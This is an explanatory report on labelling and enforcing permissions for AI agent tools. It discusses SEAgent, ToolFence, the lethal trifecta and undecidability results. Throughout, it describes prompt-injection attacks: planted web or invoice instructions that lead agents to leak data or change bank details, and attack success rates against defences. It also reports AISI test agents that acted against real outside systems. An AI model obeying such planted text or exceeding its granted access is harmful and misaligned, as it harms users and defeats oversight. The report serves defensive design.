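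Even when a publisher is honest, someone still needs to check the tool's label against what the tool does. The PDF converter could have come from an honest developer who never thought to mention the upload.

### Why no program can label every tool

A company might try to bypass publishers by writing a program that reads a tool's code and assigns the correct label. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits how well this can work. For any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "sends data outside the company", no general procedure can read the code of every possible program and always give the right answer. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) points out that "only accesses approved APIs" is such a property.

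The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard argument, which works as follows for uploads:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will upload the customer list.
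2. Take any program, and write a script that first runs it in isolation, where it can't upload anything, and then uploads the list.
3. The script uploads the list only if the first program finishes.
4. The checker's answer about the script would therefore reveal whether the first program ever finishes.
5. Since no procedure can do this for every program, the checker can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a script of a few lines that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, was still an open problem when he wrote in November 2026. Certifying the script as safe would require proving the conjecture.

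Code analysis can still be useful despite the theorem. A checker can be right about a short function that reads one table, and about most other ordinary programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from programs built to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. This is less reassuring for a shell, because each command is a new program, and an attacker may have chosen it by planting instructions.

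A category such as "opens a network connection" is also easier to check than one such as "reveals private data". If a program performs a forbidden operation, anyone who runs it for long enough will see the violation, although no amount of watching can confirm that every safe program is safe. Pérez-Acle shows that secrecy is harder to check. To find out whether a program's output depends on a secret, an observer has to compare runs with different secrets. If one run publishes something and the other is silent, the silent run may only be slow. In general, the observer can confirm neither a leak nor its absence.

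It is possible to determine what any program does within a time limit, but this can take a lot of computation. A checker can determine what a program does in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, no checker that is always correct can be much faster.

### Labelling tools within these limits

According to *Intent-Driven Computing*, no analysis of arbitrary programs can always reach an answer while catching every violation and clearing every harmless program. A company that controls an agent usually loses least by giving up on clearing every harmless program. Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that a gatekeeper does not need a verdict on every program if it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

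One way to build such a list is to restrict the tools. Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, and *The Two Boundaries* (2026) notes that questions about behaviour may become decidable in a more limited language. The sales company could replace its shell with a tool that accepts a table of figures and a chart type and writes an image to the report folder. The new tool would be easy to label because it could not run other code or open a connection. The agent could no longer do anything the tool's author did not anticipate, which matters little for a weekly chart but a great deal for a coding agent. Even with restricted tools, checking every possible sequence of calls soon becomes impractical, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

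If the company has to keep a powerful tool, it can label the tool with every effect the tool might have. The shell would then count as reading, deleting and sending data, and an agent would need permission for all three to use it. Shi and colleagues' definition of description-code inconsistency allows this, since declaring too many effects is not an error under it. But an agent without all three permissions also loses harmless uses of the shell, including running the script that draws the chart. If most tools carry most labels, administrators may also start granting every permission, and the labels would then no longer restrict what agents can do.

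Testing can correct labels that understate what a tool does. If the company ran the PDF converter on an isolated machine and monitored its network traffic, the first conversion would expose the upload. A test that finds no upload proves much less, because a tool might upload only large files or start uploading after an update. The company would need to repeat the test whenever the code changed.

Testing is harder when the publisher runs the server. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official registry had a remote address but no installable package or link to source code. A company can record what its agent sends to such a server, but it can't see where the server sends the data next. The safe label for any tool on that server is therefore "sends data outside the organisation", even if the tool's description mentions only a calculation.

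## How does a functional category become an enforced limit?

A functional category limits an agent only if software checks the agent's actions against it and can block those that fall outside it. For the sales company, the entry "send messages to addresses inside the company" has to become a test that runs whenever the agent tries to send mail. The test could run in the host, the mail service, a network filter, or a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach). Only part of the agent's activity passes through each of these, so a single entry may need several checks.

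### One call from label to refusal

Suppose a web page about a competitor contains a planted instruction, and the sales agent responds by trying to send Monday's report to an address outside the company. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe host software that treats every tool call from the model as a proposal. In a host of this kind, the call would go through five steps:

1. When the company connected its new mail provider, an administrator labelled `mail_b.deliver_message` as a tool that sends messages and recorded that its `to` argument holds the recipients.
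2. The model proposes a call by giving the tool's name and arguments. The host finds the tool in its registry and retrieves the label.
3. The host looks for a rule that covers the call. The company's rule allows tools that send messages if every recipient has a company address.
4. The host can allow the call, ask a person or refuse. It refuses, because the recipient's address is outside the company.
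5. The host tells the model about the refusal and never contacts the mail server.

Agentao's own rules select tools by name, arguments and session state, so the company would have to translate "tools that send messages" into a list of tool names. A program could update that list from the labels each time someone adds a tool.

The order of the checks matters too. Agentao first blocks actions that are unsafe under any policy. In read-only mode, it then blocks every tool without a read-only flag. Next, it checks the restrictions for the current run, the host's rules and the current mode's rules, in that order, and applies the first match. A broad permission in the host's rules therefore can't override a restriction on a particular run. If nothing matches, a registered tool runs unless its metadata requires confirmation, in which case Agentao requests it from a person.

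The mail rule would not help if the agent uploaded the report through the shell, because the host would see only a shell command. Other barriers see different parts of the action:

| Where the check runs | What it can compare with the policy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The tool's name and arguments | What the tool does once it starts |
| Service that accepts the credential | The operation and resource, whichever tool sent the request | Any distinction finer than the credential's scopes |
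| Sandbox | The files and processes a program touches | Actions in an outside service that the program can still reach |
| Network filter | The destination of a connection | What the agent sends to a permitted destination |

If the mail provider's token lets its holder send email to anyone, the host's check on recipients is the only barrier against the planted instruction. A network filter wouldn't help, because the agent needs to reach the mail provider for its ordinary work.

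### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. An annotation that marks `salesdb.run_query` as read-only is a hint, while a database account without write access is a contract. A tool using that account cannot delete orders, even if the annotation is wrong, the model is following a planted instruction and the host has allowed the call.

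The model can't override a host rule, but the rule relies on the tool's label being correct. If an administrator wrongly flags a record-deleting tool as read-only, Agentao's read-only mode won't block it. Since people and models mislabel tools fairly often, a company also needs restricted credentials or a sandbox to prevent any effect it can't tolerate.

According to the protocol's maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmation prompts annoying and rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more annotations than the protocol offers. A company can sensibly use both sandboxes and annotations, since a sandbox limits the damage when an annotation is false.

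### SEAgent: rules written over labels

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to agents. Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets limits that the programs under it can't change. SEAgent gives each tool five labels, three for the operation and two for the result it returns. The last two columns show plausible labels for two of the sales agent's tools.

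| Attribute | Possible values | `web.search` | `mail_b.deliver_message` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | External | External |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Write |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | Low | Moderate |
| Integrity of the result | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |
| Privacy of the result | General, personal | General | General |

While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools have passed information to which. Before each new call, it searches the graph for a pattern that some policy describes. A policy consists of a goal (allow, ask or deny), a path through the graph and a condition on the labels along that path. The main policy against planted instructions denies a call to tool B if information has flowed to it from tool A and these conditions hold:

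A.object = external, and A.integrity = unfiltered, and B.action = write or execute, and B.sensitivity = moderate or high

SEAgent tries the most specific policies first and applies the first match. If no policy matches, it allows the call.

With the labels in the table, this policy would stop the agent from mailing the report to an outsider after reading the planted instruction. It would also stop the ordinary Monday report, because the agent always looks up market news before it sends anything. The company could label the search tool as trusted, but then the policy would no longer protect against instructions planted in search results. A better, more specific policy would allow the mail if the recipient has a company address. SEAgent's rules can test arguments like this, although Ji and colleagues mostly avoid relying on arguments because an attacker may influence them.

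A second policy still relies on a tool's name, denying the flow of highly sensitive personal data to `send_email`. Like any prohibition by name, it would stop working if the company switched to `deliver_message`. A condition on the labels "external" and "write" would have covered both tools.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of simulated attacks, and no attack succeeded in either. On AgentDojo, which has 74 tools for tasks such as banking and travel, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an agent with no defence. On InjecAgent, which has 80 tools, the undefended rate ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the attack. In a separate test of harmless tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms when the task needed one or two tools, and stopped about 5% of tasks that needed three or more. Both false alarms followed the same pattern as the Monday report. The agent read Wikipedia,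 which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

These results depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them before the tests, so the success rate doesn't reflect labelling mistakes. The InjecAgent result is weaker evidence about data theft than it looks, because the data-theft attacks all send the data out through a Gmail tool and the second policy targets email by name. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it to.

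### ToolFence: permissions compiled for one request

A tool's label is the same whether the agent messages the right person or the wrong one. Ji and colleagues exploited a similar gap in another defence, CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance. They asked a smart-home agent to give the owner's daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in that message supplied a different ID, and the agent gave the wrong person access while running exactly the planned tools.

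*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system designed to stop such attacks. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and a set of tool definitions that the host's operators have reviewed. It is not given web pages, messages or descriptions from unreviewed publishers. The model gives each tool an effect label, such as read, communication, financial or delete, and marks which arguments are sensitive. It then drafts the smallest set of permissions, called capabilities, that the request seems to need. The host replaces the model's effect labels with those in its own reviewed list, so a payment tool that the model mislabels as a read is still treated as financial.

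For the Monday report, one capability might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool | `mail_b.deliver_message` |
| Effect | Communication |
| Recipients | The addresses in the company's record of sales managers |
| Attachment | The file that the charting step produced |
| Number of uses | 1 |

ToolFence can bind an argument to an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record, as with the recipients here, or to a value that a named tool returned earlier in the session, as with the attachment. The agent may choose values freely only for arguments that aren't sensitive.

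When the agent proposes a call, a conventional program checks it without consulting a model. The call goes ahead only if every part of this condition is true:

right stage of the task ∧ tool and effect match ∧ arguments satisfy their bindings ∧ uses left > 0

The outsider's address fails the third test, and sending the same report twice fails the fourth. If the agent needs a step that the first model didn't predict, a separate model reviews the proposed call and can have the host add a narrow capability for it. The agent must then propose the call again, and the program checks it like any other.

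Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with an undefended agent and 12 other defences on four sets of attacks. These are the results for agents running the model Qwen3-max:

| Test and type of attack | Attacks that succeed, undefended | With ToolFence | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in content | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
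| ASB: instructions in content or memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox: instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

With Llama 3.3 70B on the ASB attacks, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 45.4% to 5.1%. When Li and colleagues removed only the checks on arguments, the rate rose to 24.0%. Matching the tool and its effect, even with limits on the number of uses, therefore stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The experiment doesn't test the effect label separately from the tool's name, so we don't know how much the label contributes on its own.

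Li and colleagues also tested how narrow a capability needs to be, using 285 unauthorised calls. A capability that named only the tool let 254 of them through. Requiring arguments to come from the right source stopped 23 more. Checking the stage of the task then stopped another 113, and checking the number of uses stopped a further 113, which left 5. The last two figures are less impressive than they seem, because the researchers had deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls to the test. All five remaining calls came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord, so the system had no basis for rejecting it.

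The long attacks in AgentLAB were much harder to stop. An attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may then approve a capability that is too broad. But in the Llama experiment, removing the review altogether reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than the 40.1% completed by agents with no defence.

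A ToolFence capability always names a tool, so it isn't a purely functional permission. The functional part is the reviewed list of effects, together with the user's request. A new mail tool still needs a label in that list, but ToolFence compiles new permissions for each request.

### The case for permissions that match credentials

Halil Burak Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes 15 permissions for a fictional software company, such as `slack_read`, `database_read` and `email_send_external`. Each must correspond to a credential the company can issue or a barrier it can enforce. Noyan therefore rejects `internal_search`, which would cover several services with separate credentials.

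An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't hold, even if a planted instruction persuades it or it evades monitoring. If a permission has no credential behind it, the company has to trust the host to interpret the permission correctly on every call. A group such as `internal_search` also hides what an agent can reach. Someone who adds the personnel archive to that group gives every agent with the permission access to it, perhaps without reviewing any of those agents. If each agent instead has a list of credentials, someone has to deliberately grant each one access to the archive.

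Noyan's labelling results offer some support. A language model and a human reviewer each decided which permissions 60 tasks required, and their agreement over 688 decisions had a kappa of 0.92, well above the figures for CAISI's categories. They agreed on whether the data involved was of low, medium or high sensitivity for only 60% of the tasks. SEAgent's labels require a similar judgement. The comparison is suggestive at best, because there was only one reviewer and deciding what a task needs is different from deciding what a tool does.

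But a company can write a policy in terms of functions and still issue credentials for individual services. A program would translate each functional entry into the credentials and other barriers that it needs:

| Entry in the policy | What the company would put in place | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Read records in the sales database | A read-only account for the relevant tables | Little, if the tables contain nothing else |
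| Search internal documents | Separate read tokens for the wiki, issue tracker and chat service | Every new service widens the group |
| Send messages to addresses inside the company | A mail token, and a gateway that checks recipients | The token alone may allow any recipient |
| Read and write files in the report folder | A sandbox around the shell | No service credential covers the shell |

This answers the objection to `internal_search` on enforcement. The company can't issue one credential for the group, but it can issue three, which give the agent no more access than Noyan's scheme would have. The managers also have a shorter policy to read. His point about hidden growth still stands, though the company could address it by having the translator list every agent that would gain access and wait for a person's approval before issuing a new token. That would bring back some of the work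 that functional permissions were supposed to save.

Translation works less well when the function is narrower than any available credential. The gateway in the third row then has to hold the mail token and add it to a request only after checking the recipients. An agent that also holds the token can bypass the gateway. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) similarly recommends that a gateway or broker keep long-lived secrets away from the model and supply short-lived credentials once a request has passed the policy.

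Permissions based on credentials have the same difficulty. Noyan's policy forbids an agent to hold both `database_read` and `http_request`, because an agent with both could send out what it reads. He acknowledges this would break legitimate jobs that pass data to another system inside the company, unless the rule distinguished internal addresses from public ones. A service credential is a good place to enforce a limit, but companies often want limits on specific recipients, addresses or folders.

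### Permissions that last for one task

Noyan and ToolFence both argue that an agent shouldn't hold every permission its role might require. In Noyan's design, an agent gets a permission only if its department is eligible for it, a classifier predicts that the current task needs it, and company policy doesn't forbid combining it with the agent's other permissions. An engineering agent that has to summarise one wiki page would get access only to the wiki, even though its department is eligible for twelve other tools.

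OpenFGA, an authorisation system, can attach such permissions directly to a task. An agent starts with no permissions. A company can give one task permission to post to a single Slack channel, set that permission to expire after a period or a number of calls, and delete it when the task ends. A second agent that takes over part of the work also starts with no permissions, and the company can give it the same task or a narrower one.

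It is hard to predict which permissions a task will need. In Noyan's example, an agent investigating a fault may appear to need only the issue tracker, then learn from the ticket that it must read the source code, and finally have to run that code to reproduce the fault. A classifier that sees only the first request must either grant too little and interrupt the work or grant a broad set of permissions in advance. Even the department limits were hard to set. In 600 realistic tasks he generated, Noyan found 46 cases where a task required a permission outside its department's limits. Revising the limits and the policy, then generating the tasks again, reduced the number to three. He has not yet tested the complete design on agents, so its effect on attacks and ordinary work is unknown.

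ToolFence can add permissions during a task, which makes it better suited to open-ended work. But attackers can target this process, as the AgentLAB results show. For the weekly sales report, the company could avoid this trade-off by writing the permissions once and allowing no additions.

### Tools that can do almost anything

Simple labels don't work for a shell, because a label that lists every possible effect blocks harmless uses and one based on normal use is unsafe. Model Context Protocol's maintainers warn that a single planted instruction could lead any agent with unrestricted shell access to leak data.

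Checking arguments doesn't solve the problem either. ToolFence can fix the recipient of a payment because the payment tool has a separate field for it, but a shell usually takes one string, which is itself a program. The company could approve an exact command in advance, but an agent that writes its own scripts rarely knows the command that early.

One remedy is a narrower tool, such as the one that only draws charts, though this works better for a weekly report than for programming. A narrow tool also gives a system like ToolFence distinct arguments to check.

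Another approach is to label each call. A host could treat a command that lists files as reading, one that removes them as deleting, and one that contacts a website as network access. Agentao's "workspace-write" mode does roughly this. It allows controlled edits to files, requires confirmation for broad shell or network actions, and refuses destructive commands. An MCP working group is also considering whether software should evaluate some annotations when a tool runs, so that `salesdb.run_query` could count as read-only for one query and destructive for another. These labels are most reliable when the command is short and the host can interpret all of it. The host can learn almost nothing from the command `python make_chart.py`, because its effects depend on a file that the agent may have written a moment earlier.

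A sandbox limits what code can do, so nobody has to predict what it will do. The company could run the chart script in an environment with no network connection, no credentials and write access only to the report folder. This would change the tool to fit the category, and "Read and write files in the report folder" would be an accurate label for the shell, whatever command the agent ran. Sandboxes are harder to set up for agents that need the network, for example to download software packages. A filter can restrict these agents to a few sites, but an agent could still leak data through any permitted site that accepts uploads.

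### When the category itself is too broad

Enforcement can work perfectly and still permit more than anyone intended. In a 2026 cybersecurity test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access to provide them with the tools a real attacker has. Some agents used it to act against real systems outside the test, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Bhushan reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs and that no agent had to escape its sandbox. The access that let an agent read a web page also let it submit malicious code to a stranger's software project. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor such tests as they run.

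A category can also start out reasonably narrow and grow. Linux divides the powers of root, the all-powerful administrator account, into separate permissions called capabilities, such as one that lets a program set the system clock. CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the capability for system administration, covers operations as different as mounting file systems, managing swap space and changing the computer's name, according to the Linux man-pages. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, called it "the new root" because a hostile program that holds it can obtain all the other capabilities in several ways.

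Kerrisk found that CAP_SYS_ADMIN accounted for 451 of the 1,167 capability checks in Linux 3.2. Without device drivers and less common processor types, its share was 30%, up from 16% when Linux introduced capabilities. In a 2019 comment on LWN's *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, he put its share of all checks at just over 45%. He attributed this to poor guidance, a vague name and the lack of a central authority. A developer who didn't know which capability an administrative feature should require could always choose the one called "admin". New agent tools could end up in GovTech's category for "other programmatic interfaces" for much the same reason.

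Some developers defended grouping many powers under one capability. In an exchange archived by Openwall (2016), one argued that a shared capability is appropriate because a program that uses one administrative feature will very probably use others. A reader of Kerrisk's article preferred new powers to go into CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which everyone already treated as dangerous, because adding them to a narrower capability might give new powers to programs he had already granted it. A company takes the same risk when it adds tools to an existing functional category, since every agent with permission for that category gains access to them.

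Linux developers have moved some functions out of CAP_SYS_ADMIN. For example, version 5.8 added a separate capability for performance monitoring, according to the *capabilities* page of the Linux man-pages. But Kerrisk pointed out that when developers split a capability, the kernel must keep accepting the old one, or existing programs will stop working. A program that already holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN therefore keeps all the powers that capability grants until someone replaces the grant.

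## What happens when permitted functions are combined?

Suppose the sales company lets its agent read orders, search the web and send email to any address. Each permission is reasonable on its own. Together, they let the agent follow an instruction planted on a web page to collect customers' home addresses from the order database and email them to a stranger, using only calls that fall within permitted categories.

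A category of permissions that is safe alone can be unsafe when combined with others, because the model carries information from one tool to the next. *SoK* (2025) argues that once an agent reads outside data that nobody controls, earlier judgements that its permissions were low-risk no longer hold. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCPHunt* that read and write permissions that are harmless separately can together let an agent carry credentials from one system into another while faithfully doing its job.

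### Two rules about three properties

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warned users never to combine private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent. Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted the idea into a rule for developers.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model | [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
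| Access | The agent can reach the user's private data | [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data |
| Action | The agent can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally |
| Limit | Avoid having all three | Have at most two in a session |
| If a task needs all three | No safe option for users who combine their own tools | A person, or another reliable check, must supervise the agent |

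Both rules assume that an attacker can sometimes get a model to follow planted instructions. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes how a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

The trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers damage. An agent that reads web pages and can delete orders, but can't send anything, passes Willison's test. It fails Meta's, because deleting orders changes the state of a sensitive system.

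Willison welcomed this extension but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even if it sees no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without property B can change only systems that don't matter, such as a sandbox. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Ayzenberg's interpretation makes the rule safer but harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems matter.

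### The sales report under both rules

The trifecta marks for the sales agent's tools depend on how the company has set up those tools. Here the database account is read-only, the search tool contacts only a search provider the company trusts, and the shell runs in a sandbox that has no network connection and can access only the report folder.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
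|---|---|---|---|
| `salesdb.run_query` | Yes | No | No |
| `web.search` | No | Yes | No |
| `shell.run` | Yes | No | No |
| `mail_b.deliver_message`, any recipient | No | No | Yes |

Assigning even these marks requires some knowledge of the business. For example, if customers can type delivery notes that are stored in the orders table, the database also returns untrusted content.

Three properties give eight possible combinations:

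| Private data | Untrusted content | External communication | Tool sets with this combination | Trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No tools | Passes |
| Yes | No | No | Database, shell or both | Passes |
| No | Yes | No | Search | Passes |
| No | No | Yes | Mail | Passes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Search, with database, shell or both | Passes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Mail, with database, shell or both | Passes |
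| No | Yes | Yes | Search and mail | Passes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Search and mail, with database, shell or both | Fails |

Without the search tool, the company can choose from eight sets of tools, and all of them pass. Adding search to each set makes three of them fail. If the search tool can open any web address, six fail, including search with the database alone, because an agent can leak data by putting it in the address. An unrestricted shell has all three properties, so it fails without any other tool.

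The Monday report fails because it needs all four tools. The company can fix this with a gateway that accepts only company addresses, which removes external communication. Meta allows a similar arrangement for an email assistant that sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. On a stricter reading of the Rule of Two, the report would still fail, because the agent changes state when it saves a chart. Alhindi (2026) takes this stricter view in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, counting even adding a line to a shared ledger as a change of state.

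### Checking tools and agents one at a time

Most tools that pose a risk have only one of the three properties. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools to see which could fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. A language model flagged 5,666 of them from their descriptions. The researchers then ran the flagged tools in a real host and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of these properties. Of these, 1,043 had exactly one, 17 had two and 2 had all three. Agreement among the three reviewers had a kappa of 0.72, about the same as for CAISI's broadest categories.

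A company that looked only for tools with all three properties would therefore find almost none, yet its agent could still get all three by combining ordinary tools. Export controls have a similar weakness because buyers can link computers that each fall below a threshold into a cluster that exceeds it.

Splitting a job among several agents doesn't necessarily help. Alhindi built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Only the email agent reads messages from outside, and only the payment agent can pay. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two by itself, but they pass text to one another. Alhindi's check traces where text can travel, and the team breaks the rule if this condition holds for some agent *a*:

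*a* ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P), and *a* can change state

R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. Four of the five agents met the condition.

Alhindi then sent the team an invoice with a planted note asking it to change a supplier's bank details. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the details in 7. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The sales company could protect its report in the same way if the managers needed only competitors' prices, but not if they wanted a summary of the news.

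### Labels that follow a session

A check on a set of tools covers everything an agent might do with them. A host can be more precise by recording what the agent has already read in a session and applying stricter rules to later calls. An example from the Model Context Protocol is blocking open-world tools in any session where the agent has accessed private data.

GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted a proposal, SEP-1913, that would add the necessary labels to MCP. According to a summary in SamMorrowDrums (2025), *SEP-1862*, a server could mark each result as sensitive, private, open-world or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, describes how the labels would carry forward. In symbols, the host would update the session after each result like this:

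new sensitivity = max(old sensitivity, sensitivity of the result)

new flag = old flag ∨ flag on the result

Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, and a flag stays on once a result sets it. On Monday, the agent's first query would turn on the private flag, and the news search would turn on the open-world flag. From then on, the host could refuse mail to outside addresses but still deliver the report to the managers. In a week when the agent didn't search the web, the host could also let it write to a customer, which a check on the tool set would always forbid.

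The labels don't fall, because the model's context still contains what it has read, and the host can't tell whether an old instruction is influencing a new call. Starting a new session with an empty context removes the text, which is why Meta applies its limit to each session. But if the agent saved notes and reads them in a later session, the old text returns. So the host must label the notes too, and SEP-1913's markers are meant to persist across sessions.

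The agent also must not be able to alter the record of where data came from. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that keeps this record in the enforcement software and doesn't rely on an agent's own account. If one agent reads a phone number and another tries to send it, the system can match the two values and apply the rule.

In April 2026, SEP-1913 was still a draft, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Tool Annotations Charter* listed "whether tool results should carry annotations at all" as an open question. Even if MCP adopts the proposal, clients will have the same reasons to distrust these labels as they have to distrust the existing hints.

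### The cost in blocked work

Session rules can easily block legitimate work. Under the rule against using open-world tools after reading private data, the Monday agent couldn't search for news after fetching the orders. It could search first, but the host would still block it from emailing the report, because the mail tool can reach any address and so counts as open-world. Dumbris reports separate proposals for an `egressHint` on tools that can send data out and a `sensitiveHint` on tools that handle sensitive data. With these hints, a host could allow the search but would still need to check the mail tool's recipients.

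More precise labels would also block fewer actions. Under SEP-1862, a companion proposal, a client could send the intended arguments to the server before a call and get labels for that use. SEP-1913 would label each item in a list of search results, so that one private document wouldn't cause every result to be treated as private.

Apart from SEAgent's false alarms on about 5% of longer tasks, there are few measurements of how much these restrictions interfere with legitimate tasks, and Meta gives none for its rule. Alhindi tested a different restriction, which gives an agent only the functions its current task needs. On 37 banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few tasks the test can't rule out a real loss. In practice,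 the loss would also depend on how well a company predicts which functions a task needs, since Alhindi took the permitted functions from the benchmark's solutions.

All the attacks that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. About half used the payment function to pay the attacker. Limiting which functions an agent can combine doesn't prevent an attacker from misusing a function the task requires.

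Some systems block less work by labelling individual pieces of data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Fides, which tracks the confidentiality and integrity of data as an agent runs. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), other systems give the model a placeholder instead of the data, which avoids spreading labels too widely but can slow the agent down. The survey also calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe to do so.

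*Agenra* (2026) describes one such exception. An application can declare a step that extracts the public fields from a confidential report. The monitor marks the extract as public, and the original stays confidential. The sales company could use this to send a customer the total for one order, but it would have to make sure the step removes everything private.

### Whether a right can ever leak

Before an agent starts, a company might want to know whether any sequence of permitted actions could lead to a forbidden result. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a version of this question for access rights. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object.

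Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then follows a fixed series of steps, which can add or remove rights, subjects and objects. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

if "own" is in (owner, file), then enter "read" into (friend, file)

A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. Since owners often share files deliberately, a useful test first removes the subjects whom the owner trusts. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

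1. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the next subject, which puts the squares in order.
2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square. If the machine is reading that square, they also record the machine's current state.
3. Each command makes one kind of move by changing these rights, and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.
4. One right represents the machine's final state, so that right leaks only if the machine finishes.
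5. A procedure that could always predict leaks would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The result doesn't rule out checking a particular system or a restricted class of systems. Harrison and colleagues showed that a procedure exists for checking any system in which every command performs only one step, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof of how hard this check is.

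A procedure also exists if no command can create subjects or objects, because the number of possible tables is then finite. But it may be far too slow. With 5 subjects, 10 objects and 3 rights, each of 150 entries can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁵⁰ possible tables. Harrison and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Other restrictions allow much faster checks. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, mentions a system from the same year that a procedure can check in time proportional to the system's size.

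A functional permission scheme can remain checkable if the company fixes the agents, tools, labels and permissions in advance. No right can then leak, because no agent can grant one, so the company only has to check where data can travel. Alhindi's check does this by following links between agents. For a single session with three flags that stay on once set, a host has only eight states to consider, and the state can change at most three times.

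The check becomes harder if agents can create other agents or grant permissions as they work. Labels that only rise don't solve this by themselves, because Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the general problem is undecidable even in systems that only add rights. The company could treat each new agent as sharing all its creator's permissions and session labels. This would keep the number of cases to check small but block some harmless work.

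Checking an agent's permissions doesn't show what it will do with them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent with a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. A company can establish that an agent is unable to combine private data with outside email, but not that it will use every permitted combination well.

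### Combination rules over tool names

Combination rules are a good argument for functional categories, because writing one requires knowing what the tools do. The sales company could tell its host to refuse `mail_b.deliver_message` after the agent has used both `salesdb.run_query` and `web.search`. The host could apply this rule by matching tool names, without any labels, but whoever wrote it had to know which tool reads private data, which brings in untrusted content and which sends messages out.

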